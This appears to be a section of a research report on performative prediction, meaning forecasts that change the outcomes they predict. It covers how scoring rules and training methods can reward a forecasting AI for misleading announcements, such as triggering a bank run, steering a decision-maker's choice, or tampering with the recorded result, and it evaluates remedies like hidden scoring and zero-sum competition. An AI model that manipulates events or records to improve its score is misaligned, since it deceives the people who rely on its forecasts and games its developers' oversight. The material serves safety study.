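(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Loss from the error | Loss that remains at the truth | Expected Brier score |
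|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only true report has the worst expected score. Announcing that a shortage is certain is false, since the stations then run out only 90% of the time, but it lowers the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.10. Ordinarily the forecaster cannot reduce the loss that remains when she reports the true probability, but here she can reduce it by making the outcome more predictable. Announcing a probability of 0 lowers the expected loss by the same amount, so the score gives her no reason to prefer preventing a shortage to causing one.

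The log score has the same fault, although it would deter her from announcing exactly 0 or 1. Under this score, her best reports are about 0.96 and 0.04.

### When the best report is wrong

This example is extreme, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the problem is general. For the Brier score, the reason fits in one line. Let f′(p) be the slope of f, the rate at which the event's probability changes with the report. At a best report between 0 and 1, a small change in p leaves the expected loss unchanged, which requires

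p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½).

The left side is the report's error. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if the best report is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for all smooth, strictly proper scores. They show that if the relation between report and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relations, the probability is zero that a report between 0 and 1 is both optimal and self-consistent.

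When a forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, optimizing its score causes a small error. Suppose that reporting p gives the event a probability of f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. The self-consistent report is 0.7, but the report with the best expected Brier score is 0.77, which gives the event a 71% chance. Reporting 0.77 instead of 0.7 improves the expected score by only 0.003.

The formula also implies that the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the error can reach this bound for slopes up to one half. For example, if f(p) = 0.26 + 0.5p, reporting 1 gives the best expected score, but the event then happens only 76% of the time. For steeper slopes, the largest possible error shrinks, because announcing a forecast does more to make it come true.

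Several reports can be self-consistent at once. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The AI can truthfully announce a 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 probability of a bank run, since announcing any of these makes it the true probability. Readers would presumably prefer 0.1, which has an expected Brier score of 0.09. But the AI gets its best expected score, 0.054, by announcing 1, which causes a bank run 95% of the time.

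Sometimes no forecast can match the probability that results from announcing it. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid-19 wave is above one half. If distancing always prevents the wave, and the wave always comes without it, then a forecast above one half makes the true probability zero, and any other forecast makes it one. A matching forecast always exists if the true probability changes continuously with the forecast.

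For events with only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper scores that keep the error as small as desired, provided that the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit, but these scores penalize misreports very unevenly. If the slope is at most one half and the error must stay below one percentage point, a small misreport at a true probability of two thirds is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport at one half. A model trained on such a score might learn very little about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee is similarly uneven, and that with three or more outcomes no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

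Boeken and colleagues instead remove the reward for predictability. Suppose the same announcement applies to n towns whose shortages are independent, and a share r of them run out of fuel. The loss

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

has an expected value of exactly (p − f(p))². The self-consistent report of 0.5 now has an expected loss of 0, and announcing 1 has an expected loss of 0.01. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so it cannot grade a forecast of a single election.

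### Training on past data and on live outcomes

When a developer trains a model on resolved questions, the outcomes are already fixed. Changing the report changes the loss but not the outcome, so the model gets no reward for influencing outcomes and may not learn the report that would score best when it can influence them.

The forecasts may still become wrong once people read them. Suppose shortages occurred in 30% of weeks before the model's forecasts were public. The model learns to forecast 0.3, and publishing that forecast raises the probability to 0.34. If the developer retrains the model on the new outcomes, it learns to forecast 0.34, which raises the probability to 0.372. After ten rounds of retraining, the forecast is 0.48, and further rounds move it closer to 0.5.

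Each round of retraining treats the latest outcomes as fixed, so the forecasts move towards the self-consistent report even though it has the worst score. They become more accurate while their expected Brier score worsens from 0.226 to almost 0.25. In the bank example, repeated retraining leads to a report of 0.1 if the first report is below 0.6 and 0.9 if it is above, regardless of which scores better. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated gradient descent also converges to self-consistent reports under suitable conditions.

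Training on live outcomes can instead reward influence without anybody intending it. Suppose the model announces 0.5 in some weeks and 0.9 in others, and the developer rewards each report according to the outcome that followed it. The average loss is 0.154 for reports of 0.9 and 0.25 for reports of 0.5, so the training favours 0.9, and later 1.

Selecting the best of several models can have the same effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a model that repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both have a mean of 0, so under squared error the intended prediction is 0 for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round and removes the first number's variance from the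 expected loss in the next round.

Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With some settings, the models often made the false prediction, although the loss function was the same. In a simulated news service, this selection also made users' interests change earlier, faster and further. A developer who repeatedly keeps whichever forecaster has the best live score applies the same kind of selection more slowly.

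Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the models between copies of the environment, so that a model would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

Training on past events does not rule out the problem. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, suggests that a model trained only on historical data could learn to optimise its score in general. If it later inferred that its forecasts could affect the outcome, it might choose the forecast with the best expected score. To do this, the model would have to compare the consequences of different forecasts, which goes well beyond fitting past frequencies. Hudson gives no evidence that this has happened.

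### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to score live forecasts without rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome. The forecaster is an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. With a small probability, an automated system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If people read the answer, the oracle gets zero reward whatever happens. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the probability that the event would have if nobody read its forecast.

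*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the idea with a causal diagram in which there is no path to the reward from the world where people read the answer.

The answer can therefore be wrong when people use it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct for this company. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its error when they were public never disappeared.

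When a forecast serves as a warning, the user may want the probability that the event would have if no forecast were issued. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks hope to make the predictions false by acting on them. City officials deciding whether to evacuate need to know how many people a flood would kill if nobody left.

The method also makes training data scarce. If the system hides 1% of the forecasts, collecting 10,000 scored outcomes takes a million questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the hidden forecasts occur only in the system's planning model. No real answers are lost, but the forecasts then depend on how accurate that model is.

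People must also not react to a forecast being hidden. If they ask a second oracle instead, the first may base its forecast on a world in which they read the second one's answer. And if the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to carry out the treatment even when the forecast is hidden, or there will be no result to score.

### Competition between forecasters

Hudson's remedy is a relative score like the one some forecasting platforms use, here the others' average loss minus one's own, so that the rewards add up to zero. Suppose two forecasters announce probabilities a and b of a fuel shortage, and drivers respond to the average. The first forecaster's expected reward is

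0.2 · [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)],

which is highest at a = 0.5, whatever her rival says. If she announces 1 and her rival announces 0.5, the average is 0.75 and a shortage has a probability of 0.7. Her expected loss is 0.30 and her rival's is 0.25. Making the shortage more predictable lowers both losses, so she gains no advantage from it and is left with the cost of her own error. The self-consistent report is best for any straight-line influence with a slope below 1, as long as drivers respond to the average.

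GRPO's subtraction of the group average has a similar effect if the developer publishes the rollouts' average forecast and scores them all on the outcome that follows. All the rollouts then share any benefit from a more predictable outcome. The protection disappears if the developer publishes each rollout separately and scores it on its own outcome, or later chooses between models by their live scores.

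Hudson's theorems cover a harder problem, in which a decision-maker asks what would happen under each of several actions and then chooses one. Boeken and colleagues show that if the forecasts influence the outcome only through the choice of action, the forecast for each action can be correct even when no single overall forecast can be. But the forecaster can still improve its score by influencing that choice.

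Othman and Sandholm (2010) give an example in which a forecaster improves her score by misleading the decision-maker. Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25% of the time, and the decision-maker picks the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks A, and her expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If she gives A only a 20% chance and reports B truthfully, the decision-maker picks B, and her expected score improves to 0.1875. Her false forecast for A is never scored because nobody tries A.

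With two forecasters, the decision-maker can judge each action by the more favourable forecast. If the rival truthfully gives A a 50% chance, the decision-maker still chooses A, and the false forecast of 20% now has a higher expected loss (0.34) than the rival's (0.25). Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only her own report, the decision-maker takes the best action and receives true forecasts for it. Among scores that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this.

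The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. The theorem does not apply if one knows more than the others, a case Hudson leaves to future work. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes can also remain somewhat inaccurate. The list of actions has to be detailed enough, too. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the forecaster can still influence what he orders. Human forecasters would also have a reason to withhold information, as they do on platforms with relative scores.

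Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training was designed to account for how each forecast affected the decision-maker's choice. Without competition, the model's forecasts steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions and became less accurate across all actions. With competition, the accuracy of all forecasts and the benefit to the decision-maker both kept improving.

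In a second experiment, Hudson tried to remove manipulation that a model had already learned. One method ignored the forecasts' effect on the choice, much as training on past data does. Competition between two different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than that method did. Hudson suggests that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions under competition, which gave the model more to learn from.

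### Interference with the recorded result

A forecaster can also improve her score by changing the recorded result rather than the event. She might persuade the person who settles an ambiguous question, alter the website where a program reads the answer, or tamper with the program itself. The fuel shortage would be just as likely as before, but the record of whether it happened would be wrong.

The remedies for influence do not stop a forecaster from tampering with the recorded outcome. Hiding a forecast from the public works only if the automatic scorer resists manipulation, as Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge. Competition doesn't help either, because a forecaster who announces 1 against a rival's 0.5 gains 0.25 whenever she gets the answer recorded as "yes", whatever really happened. Preventing this requires controlling access to the records and checking outcomes against independent sources.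 *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of influential forecasts and constructs a class of scores that discourages manipulation in that model.

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to influence prices, events or recorded results. Sempere and Lawsen recount that in 2017 a little-known group called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the market PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the next day, before closing at 70. A political scientist who looked into the poll thought the group mainly wanted to mock the press, and secondarily to move the market. The group denied that it wanted to move the market. The poll influenced the price, but this case does not show that it influenced the election or how the market settled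 the bets.

A price could also affect the election. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a candidate's rising price may help her win if donors, journalists and campaign staff respond to it. It may hurt her if her supporters stay at home because they think she is certain to win, or if it mobilises her opponents. These people also respond to polls and news, and researchers have not yet separated the effect of the price from the effects of those. To do so, they would need something like an event that moved the price without otherwise changing the candidate's chances.

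An ordinary trader has little reason to try to influence an event through the market price. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the price is close to self-consistent if each trader has only a small effect on it. A single forecaster whose numbers many people follow may have more reason to try to influence the event through the forecast.

In experiments by Krueger and colleagues and by Hudson, models learned to influence outcomes in artificial environments built to make this possible. These experiments did not show a model trained on real forecasting questions changing an event or interfering with its resolution. The language models trained by Turtel and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues could not do this during training, because they learned from past events.
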